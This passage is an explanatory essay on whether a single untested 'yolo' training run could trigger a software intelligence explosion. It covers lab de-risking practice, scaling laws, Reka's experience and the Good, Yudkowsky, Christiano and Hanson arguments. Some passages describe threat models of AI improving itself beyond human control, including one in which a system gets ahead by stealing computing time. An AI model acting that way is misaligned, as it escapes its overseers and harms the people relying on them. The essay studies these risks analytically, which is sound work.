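# Could a single "yolo run" set off an intelligence explosion in AI without a body?

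## What is a "yolo run", and what is it feared to cause?

A yolo run is a large AI training run that tries an ambitious new design all at once, without first testing its separate parts at small scale. "Yolo" stands for "you only live once". In an intelligence explosion, AI speeds up AI progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less. The worry is roughly that a company could skip its usual tests, start a very large run under loose supervision, and end up with a system that builds better successors faster than anyone can react, without any robots or new factories.

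The worry combines ideas from two separate discussions. Engineers who talk about yolo runs are mostly concerned with getting a good model out of scarce hardware and little time, while people who write about intelligence explosions mostly want to know what happens once machines can do research. Connecting the two takes several further assumptions, which are only clear to someone with some idea of how developers make a large model.

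### How developers make a large model

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). A training run is one continuous computation that adjusts the parameters. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) say in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that current runs can last three months or more.

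Pretraining comes first and usually takes the longest. The model receives a passage from an enormous collection of text and predicts the next token, and an algorithm then adjusts every parameter slightly to make the right answer more probable. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned a great deal about language, facts and code, but it is still awkward to use. All later training is called post-training. It includes training the model to imitate good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If a program can compute the score reliably, for instance by checking whether code passes its tests, the score is called a verifiable reward. Chan and colleagues note that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on such rewards.

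Compute means either the computing hardware available or the number of arithmetic operations a run uses, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for pretraining is six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens of text would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* puts the computing power for training a model at 100 to 1,000 times the power for running it. A company that has just finished a run therefore owns enough chips to run a great many copies of the resulting model.

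Before training starts, people have to choose the hyperparameters, such as how many layers the model has, how much each update changes the parameters (the learning rate), and how much text the model processes per step. These choices interact, so a learning rate that suits one design can work badly for another. Engineers use the term "de-risking" for testing such choices at small scale before paying for the large run.

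### Wei's yolo run and Amodei's

The usual definition of a yolo run comes from Jason Wei, who wrote it while a researcher at OpenAI. Latent Space's *The 10,000x Yolo Researcher Metagame*, a 2024 podcast interview with Yi Tay of the start-up Reka, quotes it in its introduction. Wei wrote that a yolo run "directly implements an ambitious new model without extensively de-risking individual components." He contrasted it with the standard academic advice to change one thing at a time, which he said he follows "quite religiously." Changing one thing at a time is reliable because the researcher has to understand what each component does, but it is slow, especially for learning how the components affect each other. In a yolo run, the researcher sets the hyperparameters largely by intuition, decides by intuition which parts of the model matter, and tries to foresee what will go wrong.

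Suppose, for illustration, that a design has ten settings with three plausible values each. Changing one setting at a time from a baseline takes 21 runs and doesn't show how the settings interact. Trying every combination takes 3¹⁰, or 59,049 runs. A yolo run tries just one combination. If the researcher has an 80 per cent chance of guessing each setting correctly, and the guesses are independent, all ten will be right about 11 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per setting, that rises to about 60 per cent. A researcher who is moderately better at each choice is therefore much more likely to get the whole design right, which would explain why Wei was so impressed by people with that judgement.

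Wei wrote that he had several times seen someone get a state-of-the-art model from a yolo run on the first or second try, and that such runs can carry a team forward when everybody else is stuck. He wanted these researchers to have as many chips as they liked. Tay described yolo runs as a necessity at Reka, which lacked the compute for systematic tests. Wei had in mind runs that either waste hardware on a bad model or get one team past its own obstacle, and his passage does not discuss danger.

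"Yolo" is also used more loosely to mean recklessness about risk, and its best-known use in AI is about money. On 3 December 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models), told an audience at the *New York Times* DealBook Summit that "there are some players who are YOLOing". Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning* took this as a criticism of OpenAI, though Amodei declined to name anyone. He argued that because data centres take one to two years to build, a company must commit now to computing capacity for 2027 without knowing what it will earn by then. He said Anthropic's own revenue for the following year might be $20 billion or $50 billion. A company that buys for the optimistic case and gets the timing slightly wrong can go bankrupt.

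The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk* defined "yolo" as an "all-or-nothing investment strategy", and Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025) reported the interview as a warning about spending commitments. Amodei told the DealBook audience that he felt "really solid" about the technology itself. He repeated the warning about spending in February 2026. Ma's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (2026) reports him saying that if he bought compute for a trillion dollars of revenue and only $800 billion arrived, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy.

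Amodei's remark is therefore not evidence that rival laboratories skip technical tests or safety checks. They might skip them, since a company that has promised to pay out more than it earns has a reason to hurry its next model. But that is a guess about incentives, and Amodei did not make it in either interview.

### Good's argument for an explosion

The other half of the fear is some sixty years old. The statistician I. J. Good sketched it at least twice. Good (1962) imagined that people would educate a machine, explain to it how it was built, and then have it design a successor that was bigger and yet much more economical, after which science would develop explosively. The version that everyone quotes is from Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, an article that later writers mostly date to 1965. Laid out step by step, it runs:

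1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better still.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

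Good was recommending the thing. His article opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. (Later quotations often drop both the opening and the proviso about docility.)

Step 3 follows easily from the two before it. Step 4 needs a further assumption, because each machine might design a better one but with the gains shrinking each time. The philosopher David Chalmers made that assumption explicit in *The Singularity* (2010), calling it a proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He also described how the thesis could fail, with a 10 per cent gain yielding perhaps only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Intelligence would then level off about 21 per cent above its starting point, far short of an explosion. If the gain instead stayed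 at 10 per cent per generation, intelligence would pass a hundred times its starting level after 49 generations. Whether step 4 holds depends on which pattern is closer to the truth, a question Good passed over when he wrote "unquestionably".

Thorstad (2022) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the hypothesis rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that Chalmers's defence of it fails. Economists have since studied the question using growth models with estimates from real data.

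Two other points in Chalmers bear on the yolo-run fear. First, his argument needs only a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and a correlation between that capacity and other things people care about, such as skill at science or weapons design. It doesn't require intelligence to be a single measurable thing. Whether the correlation holds has to be established for each skill, so a system could become extraordinarily good at writing AI code but much less so at everything else. Second, his conclusion holds only in the absence of "defeaters", by which he meant disasters, disinclination and active prevention, so the argument already allows for people deciding to stop the process.

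### Explosions on existing chips

The older arguments usually assumed new hardware. Good's 1962 machine was meant to design a larger one. Chalmers also recounts a "speed explosion" that Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 1996 (and later disowned), in which computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' subjective working time. Once the designers are AI systems running on the faster chips, the next doubling takes one calendar year, then six months, then three, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Physical limits would eventually stop this, but well before then, each doubling would require manufacturing a new generation of processors.

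Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* defines a software intelligence explosion as AI systems becoming dramatically more capable through software improvements that raise performance on existing hardware, without new manufacturing. These improvements are better network architectures, training methods, data and scaffolding (the programs around a model that give it tools and memory). Chan and colleagues describe a loop with two parts. AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, because they do research tasks faster and better and because a company can run many of them. The enlarged workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. People call this recursive self-improvement, though in practice the system that does the improving is usually a predecessor of the one that benefits.

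Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, says in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that perhaps only "double digits" of top human researchers drive the biggest innovations today, while a company with capable enough AI could run thousands or millions of copies of it to do research. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* makes one of the strongest forecasts of the result: a decade of algorithmic progress, more than five orders of magnitude (a factor of 100,000), in a year or less. This forecast is a projection from assumptions about the loop, and nobody has observed anything like it.

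Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and it can be quick or slow. Some researchers call an explosive takeoff "foom", a comic-book word used this way since 2008, according to Der Spiegel (2026). Non-embodied AI acts only through computers and networks. It can write code, start experiments, send messages and pay people to do things, but it has no robot body, so it needs people to do any physical work. Non-embodied AI would produce a software explosion inside a data centre.

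### Fast and sudden are different things

Fast progress is different from sudden progress. Suppose a laboratory finishes a slightly better model every week for a year, and in that year makes as much progress as would once have taken a decade. That is very fast, but nothing startling happens in any single week. Now suppose another laboratory gets nowhere for three years, then completes one run whose model is exactly as good as three years of ordinary progress would have made it. The improvement is sudden, but the average pace over those three years is ordinary.

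A yolo run matters mainly to how sudden an intelligence explosion would be, while the feedback loop mainly affects its speed. Evidence for one is weak evidence for the other. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* similarly breaks a singularity hypothesis down into a quantity, a claim that the quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, and a claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. That discontinuity is in human affairs, so a smooth but steep enough growth curve could produce it.

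### Five claims inside one fear

No prominent researcher seems to have joined the phrases "yolo run" and "intelligence explosion" into one explicit argument. Wei wrote about research skill and Amodei about debt and data centres. Chan and colleagues, whose co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, take the explosion very seriously, but long training runs enter their analysis as something that might slow the loop down. The fear of a yolo run that sets off an explosion therefore combines two separate discussions, and it needs all of the following to be true:

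1. A laboratory gambles. It puts a large share of its compute into a design whose parts it has not tested.
2. That one run produces a large jump, well beyond what the previous model could do, and in particular a jump in the ability to do AI research.
3. The jump feeds on itself. The new system improves its successor by enough that the gains grow, or at least do not fade, from one generation to the next.
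4. All this happens without bodies or new factories, on chips that the company already has.
5. Nobody stops it, whether because nobody notices in time, because those who notice lack the authority, or because those with the authority would rather continue.

We need evidence about engineering practice and budgets to judge whether laboratories gamble, and evidence about growth rates to judge whether gains fade from one generation to the next. Less depends on the claim about gambling, because a feedback loop could also start from a long series of cautious, well-tested models. For most people who worry about an intelligence explosion, that is the central case. Refuting the claim would therefore rule out a yolo run as the cause, but an explosion would still be possible. If gains fade, however, even a spectacular run would produce one much better model, followed by ordinary progress.

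A laboratory that gambles on a run by skipping technical tests is not necessarily careless about safety. De-risking means checking whether a design will train properly and is worth the money. Governance is separate and includes deciding who may approve the run, what dangerous abilities the staff test for, who gets access to the model first, and who outside the company hears about it.

A yolo run can be well governed. For example, a small team might launch an untried design on an isolated cluster, which is technically a yolo run, but pause at fixed points to test for dangerous abilities. An independent reviewer could end the run, and no one in the company could use the model until outside testers had finished. Another laboratory might spend half a year on small-scale tests, and its big run might then match the predicted error precisely. This would not be a yolo run in Wei's sense, but the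 laboratory might give the model broad access to the company's code and research systems that same afternoon (an internal deployment) without any safety evaluation.

The two kinds of care are still somewhat connected. A team that has tested its recipe at several sizes can compare the large model with a forecast and notice when the results are unexpected. A team on a yolo run has less to compare with, so it needs to rely more on tests of the model itself, both during the run and before deployment.

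## How do laboratories prepare a large training run, and what does a yolo run skip?

A laboratory can usually afford to train its largest model only once. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) gave this as the reason for getting the settings right in advance in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, and *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) still describes frontier models the same way. Laboratories therefore do most of the work beforehand, on models small enough to discard, and a yolo run skips most of that work.

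Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report of June 2026, describes the work in unusual detail. The model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks. Only about 35 billion of its roughly 1 trillion parameters are active for a given token. Microsoft AI pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens with 8,192 GPUs. The rule of six operations per parameter per token, applied only to the active parameters, gives about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

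### Ablations

Engineers compare pretraining runs mainly by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. At each point in the text, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is the average of these values over all tokens. A loss of 2 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens was about 13.5 per cent.

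An ablation compares training runs that differ in one respect, so any difference in loss comes from that change or from chance. Microsoft AI expresses the comparison as a number called the efficiency gain. The team trains its current design at several sizes and fits a curve that gives the loss for any amount of compute. It then trains the altered design and uses the curve to find how much compute the current design would have needed to reach the same loss. The efficiency gain is that amount divided by the compute the altered design used. A gain of 1.3 means the current design would need 30 per cent more compute for the same result.

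One of these ablations put experts in every layer, where the existing design had them in every second layer. With a shared expert added, the change scored 1.03 by operation count but only 0.82 by running time on the team's own hardware, and the team kept the old layout.

### The ladder

A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Microsoft AI observes that the apparent benefit of a new idea or dataset often shrinks as compute grows, so a single small test isn't enough. Reka co-founder Yi Tay writes in *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness as a startup* that researchers at large companies usually address this by running experiments at 1 billion parameters, picking the winners, and repeating at 8 billion, 64 billion and 300 billion.

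Microsoft AI's ladder has eight model sizes, from 365 million to 35.6 billion active parameters. The number of layers determines the rest of each model's shape, which keeps the sizes comparable. Each change the team accepts becomes part of the baseline that the next change has to beat. The fifth generation of the design was 1.69 times as efficient as the second. To choose the training text, the team trained several thousand small models on different mixtures of code, science, web pages and other text.

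### Forecasting the large run

Once a laboratory has results from several sizes, it can fit a scaling law and forecast the loss of a model it has not yet trained. The best-known one is the Chinchilla formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because natural text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the loss added because the model is finite, and B/D^β is the loss added because the amount of training is finite. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

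In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to data recovered from a chart in the original paper and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. We can use these values to compare Gopher and Chinchilla, two models trained with about the same amount of compute. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, and 70 billion to the power 0.3478 is about 5,915. Dividing 482.01 by 5,915 gives a size penalty of 0.0815. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and 1.4 trillion to the power 0.3658 is about 27,740. Dividing 2085.43 by 27,740 gives a data penalty of 0.0752.

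| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.0503 | 0.1321 | 1.9996 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |

Gopher has the smaller size penalty, but it was trained on so little text that its data penalty outweighs that advantage. The formula puts Chinchilla ahead by about 0.026, and Chinchilla did beat Gopher across a wide range of tests.

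The forecast is less certain than its four decimal places suggest. With the coefficients from the original fit, Chinchilla's predicted loss is about 1.921. The two fits' predictions for Chinchilla differ by twice the gap between the two models in the table, although both fits rank the models the same way. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a fitting program that had stopped too early and an exponent that the published paper had rounded too coarsely. Correcting the coefficients lowers the recommended amount of training data from about 70 tokens per parameter to about 20.

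A formula can fit old runs well and still forecast larger ones poorly. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to the smaller runs in the original data and tested it on larger ones, up to 50 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The formula became less accurate as the gap in compute widened. Their own formula extrapolated better, over gaps of up to a thousandfold. But their largest runs used about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of what Microsoft AI used for pretraining.

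Commercial models often also require laboratories to extrapolate from tests to a run with many more tokens per parameter. Twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often train far past that ratio to get a small model that is cheap to run. Microsoft AI used about 865 tokens per active parameter in its main run, compared with 100 to 200 in most of the architecture tests that shaped it.

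### Carrying the settings up

The best learning rate for a small model is often wrong for a large one, and searching for the best value at full size would mean paying for several large runs. Engineers can avoid this with hyperparameter transfer, which *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) defines as finding the best settings on small models and extrapolating them with a scaling rule.

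The standard rule is the maximal update parameterization, or μP. It adjusts learning rates to the network's width (how many numbers each layer uses to represent a token), aiming to make one training step change the layer's output by a similar amount at any width. For the expert weights in a mixture of experts, *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* makes the learning rate inversely proportional to width, so a model four times as wide gets a quarter of the rate.

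This can save a lot of money. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) reports that the method's inventors tuned a model with 40 million parameters and carried the settings over to one with 6.7 billion, and that the tuning cost only 7 per cent as much as the full pretraining. But the method doesn't reliably cover changes in architecture, batch size (how much text the model processes per step) or the length of training. Longer runs, for example, work best with a lower peak learning rate, even when the width stays the same.

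The theory behind the rule is also in some doubt. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, found that its assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training. They argue that weight decay, a setting that steadily pulls parameters towards zero, stabilises training for the rest of the run. Engineers can use a method without knowing exactly why it works, but they will find it harder to predict when it will fail.

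### Launch and monitoring

After the launch, engineers watch the loss. A sudden spike may pass, or the run may never recover. Microsoft AI saw several spikes early in its 30-trillion-token run and left the settings alone, and the loss came back down each time. From its logs, the lab linked the spikes mostly to code data and to moments when the router sent too many tokens to a few experts.

The company had more trouble with reinforcement learning. Small numerical differences between the software that generated the model's attempts and the software that trained on them sometimes built up until performance collapsed. Restarting from an earlier saved copy often didn't help, because the parameters had been damaged many steps before anyone could see it in the scores. To fix this, the team collected around a million of the model's successful attempts, trained a fresh copy to imitate them, and continued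 from there.

Microsoft AI's report also has a section called "YOLO", but the letters stand for "You Only Launch Once", the name of its software for spreading training across thousands of chips. The software is unrelated to yolo runs in Wei's sense, and its design is closer to the opposite of that approach. The company gives up some speed so that two pretraining runs with the same configuration and hardware produce bit-for-bit identical models, which makes it much easier to find out whether an odd result comes from a design change or a faulty machine.

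### Tested runs that disappointed

The best-documented disappointments are Gopher, GPT-3 and several other large models of the same period. Developers at the time relied on a scaling law from Kaplan and colleagues (2020), which recommended that a developer with ten times the compute train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that this left the models badly undertrained. Chinchilla, with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and over four times the text, scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, more than 7 points above Gopher.

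The evidence here is strong because it comes from a direct comparison at roughly equal compute, and the Gopher paper's first author is also an author of the Chinchilla paper. These models worked, but their developers could have had better ones for the same money. Part of the cause was an interaction between the learning-rate schedule and the length of the run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, whatever its length. A schedule meant for a long run makes a model look worse than it should when it is measured early, and this biased the conclusion towards larger models and less text.

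Microsoft AI also reports a disappointment, and includes the loss curves. In an earlier generation, it prepared two mixtures of training text, one heavy in code and the other in science and mathematics. The science mixture did better on science text in the smaller tests, as the team had intended. The team then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mixture, for about 20 trillion tokens. Midway through, the curves crossed, and the code mixture finished ahead on science too. The two runs together used about 5.5 × 10²⁴ operations by the rule of six, nearly as much as the final model's main pretraining run.

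The reversal is well sourced, but the explanation is only the team's hypothesis. Two sources of high-quality but repetitive science text made up 11.8 per cent of the science mixture and 0.3 per cent of the code mixture. The team suspects that these sources helped small models but added little for a large one. Afterwards, the team looked at how each mixture's results changed with scale. In the final selection, the best mixture at the smaller size was also the best at the larger size.

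Neither case was a yolo run. In both, people had done experiments that misled them about what would happen at a larger size. There is much less evidence on yolo runs that failed, probably because a company has little to gain from publishing them. Wei's account covers yolo runs that he saw succeed.

### What Reka did

Reka is the main documented case of a company that relied on yolo runs. Tay left Google around April 2023 to help found it. According to Latent Space, Reka had about $60 million in funding and 20 employees, with fewer than five people working on pretraining. It rented its chips, and most arrived in December 2023, after long delays. Until then, the team had about 500 GPUs of an older type. Some of the rented clusters failed every few hours, and Tay said in the interview that one bad machine stops the entire training job.

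Reka mostly could not run sweeps, in which engineers train many copies of a model to compare values of a setting. The 64-billion-parameter stage of Tay's ladder would have been about three times the size of Reka Flash, the 21-billion-parameter model the company was trying to build. Tay writes that the team had to "abandon the systematicity of Bigtech" and rely largely on instinct.

He doesn't list exactly what Reka changed at once. He does say that the training software, the infrastructure and the data all differed from what he had used at Google. Still, the team was gambling less than the word "yolo" suggests. It ran some tests at around 4 billion parameters, and if the loss went wild there, it knew that the recipe was bad. Tay was also conservative about architecture. At Google, he and his colleagues had compared many variants of the standard network and found that most changes made no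 difference, and he considered the version that had survived very hard to beat. (He declined to describe Reka's exact set-up.)

Reka released Flash in February 2024, then the larger Reka Core and a 7-billion-parameter model in April. Core entered a public leaderboard at number seven, among models that normally came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. According to Tay, Reka had matched Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 in less than a year.

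That is impressive for a handful of people, but the account comes from a co-founder, and start-ups whose gambles failed are less likely to write about them. Reka also caught up with models that others had already built. Its experience is evidence that skilled people can skip many tests and still get a good model, but much weaker evidence that skipping them can put anyone far ahead of the field.

### The odds of ten good guesses

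Wei warned that a single bad hyperparameter can make a run fail. In the earlier example of ten independent settings that must all be right, 95 per cent confidence in each gave the run about a 60 per cent chance of success. At 90 per cent, the chance drops to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. A second attempt at the same odds raises the chance of at least one success to 84 per cent in the first case and 58 per cent in the second. Wei wondered whether "a little bit of divine benevolence" was involved when someone succeeded on the first or second try, but a researcher who is right about each setting 95 per cent of the time would probably succeed within two tries without it.

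Independence is a poor assumption, though, and the true chance of success could be higher or lower than it implies. If all ten choices depend on the same belief about how large models behave, they would be right or wrong together, and the run would succeed 90 per cent of the time. If instead the errors never coincided, the ten separate 10 per cent risks would add up to 100 per cent, so every possible run would contain exactly one mistake and fail. Being 90 per cent sure of each choice is therefore compatible with any chance of success from zero to 90 per cent. At 95 per cent per choice, the range is 50 to 95 per cent.

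Interactions between choices cause a different problem, because the right learning rate may depend on the batch size and the length of the run. Choices are also rarely just right or wrong. Gopher's developers badly misjudged the balance between model size and training data, but the model was still usable.

A sensible researcher would also avoid making ten equally risky choices. If six of them are standard parts with a 99 per cent chance of working, and the other four are guesses with a 90 per cent chance, the run succeeds about 62 per cent of the time, again assuming independence. This is closer to Tay's approach, and it probably explains some of Reka's success.

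### What the missing tests would have caught

A team that skips ablations mostly loses its understanding of how its changes interact. If a yolo run goes badly, the engineers have one loss curve and ten possible causes. If it goes well, they may still not know which changes helped, so they could carry a harmful one into the next model without noticing.

A team that skips the ladder gets no warning of instability and changes in ranking that appear only at larger sizes. The ladder can't reveal all of them, as Microsoft AI's two mixtures show, but results from several sizes can at least show a benefit shrinking as models grow.

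Unexpected behaviour is harder to catch even with a complete set of tests, because the tests mostly forecast loss, and a run can match its predicted loss exactly yet still produce a model that surprises its makers. Microsoft AI describes finding the pretraining measures that best predict later performance as an open challenge. As its model reasoned at greater length during reinforcement learning, foreign words began to appear in the model's English reasoning, coinciding with numerical trouble in training. The team added a reward for consistent English. A loss forecast would not have predicted the problem.

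### Why the largest runs get the most testing

If a run costs 100 units and has a 35 per cent chance of working, a laboratory that retries until it succeeds will spend about 286 units on average, assuming that a failed run produces nothing usable and every retry has the same odds. If the laboratory first spent 20 units on tests that raised the chance to 90 per cent, the average total would fall to about 131. With these odds, testing saves money as long as it costs less than about 1.7 times as much as the run.

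That condition is easy to meet for a giant run, where tests on much smaller models cost a fraction of the total, but hard for a run like Reka's, where a thorough ladder of tests could have cost more than the product. So the companies with the most compute have the strongest commercial reason to test before their largest runs, whatever they think about safety. A race could give them a reason to test less, since tests take time.

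Wei saw yolo runs succeed at OpenAI, so a shortage of chips can't be the only reason people attempt them. But he doesn't say how large they were. A rich laboratory can let a talented researcher try an untested design on a few per cent of its chips and, if the model turns out well, test the recipe at larger sizes before committing the rest. The feared scenario requires a company to skip those larger tests and use a large share of its hardware to train the untested design. Even a careful company takes some of this risk whenever it trains its largest model yet, because no earlier test was that big.

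## Can one training run produce a sudden jump in capability?

Any successful run with a better design improves on the last model by some amount. The fear about yolo runs is justified only if one run could produce an improvement so large that neither the company nor its rivals would soon have achieved it by ordinary means. To judge whether one could, we need a way to compare the improvement from a single run with ordinary progress.

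### Converting efficiency into years

Researchers often measure progress in training software by how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls. A common estimate is that it falls by a factor of three each year, so a laboratory could match this year's model next year with a third of the compute. If a new design is m times as efficient as the current one, and software normally improves by a factor of g each year, the design is equivalent to ln m / ln g years of ordinary progress.

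If software efficiency triples each year, a run ten times as efficient as its predecessors equals about 2.1 years of progress (ln 10 / ln 3). If it improves sixfold a year, the run equals only 1.3 years. Rivals also buy more chips in the meantime. Globaia, which compiles AI statistics from Epoch AI and other researchers, puts the growth in training compute at five times a year. Combined with threefold software progress, that makes a factor of 15 a year, so rivals without the new design would catch up in about ten months.

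| Yearly improvement | Run 10 times as efficient | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 (software only) | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 (software only) | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 15 (software and hardware) | 0.85 years | 1.7 years | 2.6 years |

Even the tenfold gain would be remarkable. Nine changes that each raised efficiency 1.3-fold would together raise it 10.6-fold, but only if none of them interfered with the others. Microsoft AI's fifth-generation design was 1.69 times as efficient as its second, which equals about six months of progress at a rate of threefold a year. At that rate, a single run would need a design about 59,000 times as efficient as the old one to deliver a decade of software progress.

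A yolo run in which several good ideas all worked might put a company a year or two ahead. To set off an intelligence explosion by itself, the run would need to produce a much larger gain, or there would have to be a threshold past which a modest gain has enormous effects.

### Yudkowsky's threshold

The best-known argument for such a threshold is in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. Whether the reaction grew depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away. In Fermi's pile, k reached 1.0006, and the output doubled every two minutes.

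The output grew that slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons arrived late, from the decay of short-lived fission products. Counting only the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, k was 0.9946. If k had been about 0.6 per cent higher, k for the prompt neutrons alone would have been 1.0006, and the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky says he intends no argument by analogy, since uranium isn't intelligent. But the pile does show how a process that feeds on itself can change speed enormously after a small change in one number. A yolo run might not need to produce a spectacular model, then. It might only need to produce one slightly better at AI research than the last, if the last one was just short of the threshold. (The equivalent of k for AI research is the returns to research effort.)

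He describes three scenarios for AI, depending on k. With k well below 1, each improvement makes the next one harder to find, and progress dies out. With k slightly above 1, AI adds to economic growth, which speeds up gradually. With k far above 1 and quick reinvestment, the first system to get sustained returns from improving itself gets far ahead of all others. It does this by rewriting its own software, or by buying or stealing computing time, without waiting for new chip factories.

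Yudkowsky lists several ways this could begin. A research breakthrough might let the AI redesign more of its own algorithms, or someone rich might run algorithms that scale tolerably well on "an unprecedented amount of computing power". The second is close to a yolo run, although he described it a decade before Wei used the term. He was very unsure how long the next stage would last and gave a range from seconds to years.

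### The argument from human evolution

Yudkowsky's main evidence that k could be large is the fossil record. The changes from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* each took very roughly two million years. Natural selection worked in much the same blind way throughout, so he argues that the second change should have taken far longer, perhaps ten times as long, if intelligence became steeply harder to improve as it rose. He concedes that this summary is "incredibly oversimplified."

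His next step is to "fold in" the curve. Evolution applied roughly steady pressure from outside and produced steady gains. An AI that redesigned itself would apply more pressure with each gain, so its progress would accelerate. He expects any self-improving mind either to get stuck without outside help or to enter an intelligence explosion. Few, he thinks, would improve slowly and steadily for long, because each improvement would bring them closer to the point where progress becomes explosive.

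Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, answered the evolutionary argument in a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds. He pointed out that evolution was selecting for survival and reproduction on the savannah, and hardly at all for the ability to build a technological civilisation. When human ancestors began to benefit from language and shared knowledge, selection started to favour abilities it had not favoured before. The rapid rise of humans may therefore reflect a change in what evolution was optimising for. AI developers optimise for useful abilities from the beginning and sell partial successes, so they are unlikely to leave such a large gain unexploited.

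Christiano also argued against expecting a sharp breakthrough. Before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, somebody will probably build a mediocre one, and before that a poor one. People will use even the poor one if it is worth the cost, so the world will already be changing quickly when the excellent one arrives. He proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even that would be faster growth than any in economic history.

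Events so far look more like Christiano's sequence. Companies have used AI as a research assistant for years, before any system could do the whole job. But Yudkowsky's claim was about a mind improving itself without outside help, and people still direct the research at every laboratory. The gradual arrival of assistants is much better evidence about the period before AI can improve itself unaided than about what would happen afterwards.

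### Hanson's objection about a single project

In a 2008 debate on a shared blog, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mostly about whether one project could overtake the rest of the world. Hanson saw innovation as a huge number of small improvements, spread over many firms that copy and trade with each other. A project that kept to itself would have to match all of their progress alone.

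In 2013, Yudkowsky described a similar view as the case for k slightly above 1. He attributed it roughly to Hanson, but said Hanson had not confirmed the description. On this view, world economic growth has been approximately exponential for decades, even though the people producing it are intelligent and constantly reinvest what they learn. One AI would be a tiny addition to an economy of seven billion people.

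Hanson predicted that the world economy would eventually take between a month and a year to double. He expected the economy to speed up as a whole, with no single machine outpacing it.

Yudkowsky answers that farming, science and computers all brought gains, but people have never been able to use those gains to speed up their neurons or improve their brains' algorithms. An AI could make the equivalent changes to itself, so the growth record of human economies might be a poor guide to how fast it would improve. He also complained that one of Hanson's formal models left out smarter-than-human minds. Hanson replied that leaving a factor out of a model doesn't mean he thinks it is negligible.

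Neither described today's industry very well. A handful of companies train the leading models, each with far more staff and hardware than a basement project, but they copy each other quickly and hire each other's researchers. We can measure how quickly they copy from the record of reasoning models, discussed below.

### Byrnes's missing algorithm

In 2025, Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, revived the case for a sudden jump. He accepts that large language models improve fairly smoothly, but doubts that they will ever become generally superhuman. He expects someone to discover a different kind of learning algorithm that will.

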